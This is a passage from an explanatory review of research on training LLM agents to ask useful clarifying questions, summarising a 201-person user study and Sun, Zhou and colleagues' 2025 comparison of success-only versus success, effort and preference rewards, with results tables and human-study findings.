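A study with 201 people provides a more independent check. Each participant wrote a document with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Wu and colleagues report that the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original. Participants took longest with the prompted model because it often asked unnecessary questions. Participants rated the quality of their own documents, so the study does not show that an outside reader would have preferred the ones written with the trained model.

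The trained model still had some of the eleven-question agent's habits. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

### The effect of leaving ease out of the reward

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares training on success alone with training on three rewards. The researchers gave a 36-billion-parameter model vague requests to find the relevant code in a software project or research a question on the web. A language model played users with different preferences, such as answering questions only at the beginning.

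The full reward is the sum of three parts:

- Success: whether, or how well, the agent completed the task.
- Effort: a bonus of 0.05 if every question was easy for the user to answer. Each question the user could not answer cost 0.1, and each one that required extra work, such as inspecting the code, cost 0.5.
- Preferences: a bonus of 0.05 for following the user's preferences, with penalties for breaking them.

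These are the average scores out of 100. A session counted as low-effort only if the agent avoided both kinds of burdensome question:

| Measure | Before training | Success reward only | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding code: success | 38.6 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Finding code: low effort | 43.7 | 42.5 | 75.6 |
| Finding code: preferences | 69.1 | 57.4 | 89.3 |
| Web research: success | 18.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
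| Web research: low effort | 37.6 | 39.6 | 47.7 |
| Web research: preferences | 64.8 | 48.2 | 76.9 |

Training on success alone made the agent more successful but worse at following users' preferences, while its effort score hardly changed. Adding the other rewards improved both preference-following and the effort score, and barely reduced success. This is the clearest evidence here that a success reward can fail to improve ease of use or even worsen it, and that this can be avoided.

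The effort score partly depends on success, because a session also counted as high-effort if the agent gave a wrong answer to a vague request without asking anything. The results also come from simulated users, though the agent did about as well when other language models played them. When Sun and colleagues tested complete software repairs, success on vague requests rose from 29% to about 36%, but success on precise requests fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

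They then had 33 people with programming experience work through 100 repair tasks with each of three agents:

| | Original model | All three rewards | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overall rating | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| Problems resolved | 70% | 71% | 85% |

The trained agent resolved barely more problems than the original but got a higher rating, probably because it was easier to work with. It nearly matched GPT-5's rating despite resolving far fewer problems. The 300 sessions came from only 33 people, so the differences are less certain than the number of sessions suggests.

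The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and people considered the number about right in 79%. But it asked more high-effort questions than the other two agents, even though these questions had carried the largest penalty in training. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between simulated and real effort. Some participants complained of excessive or generic questions, and of an agent that kept repeating itself when they could not supply a detail.
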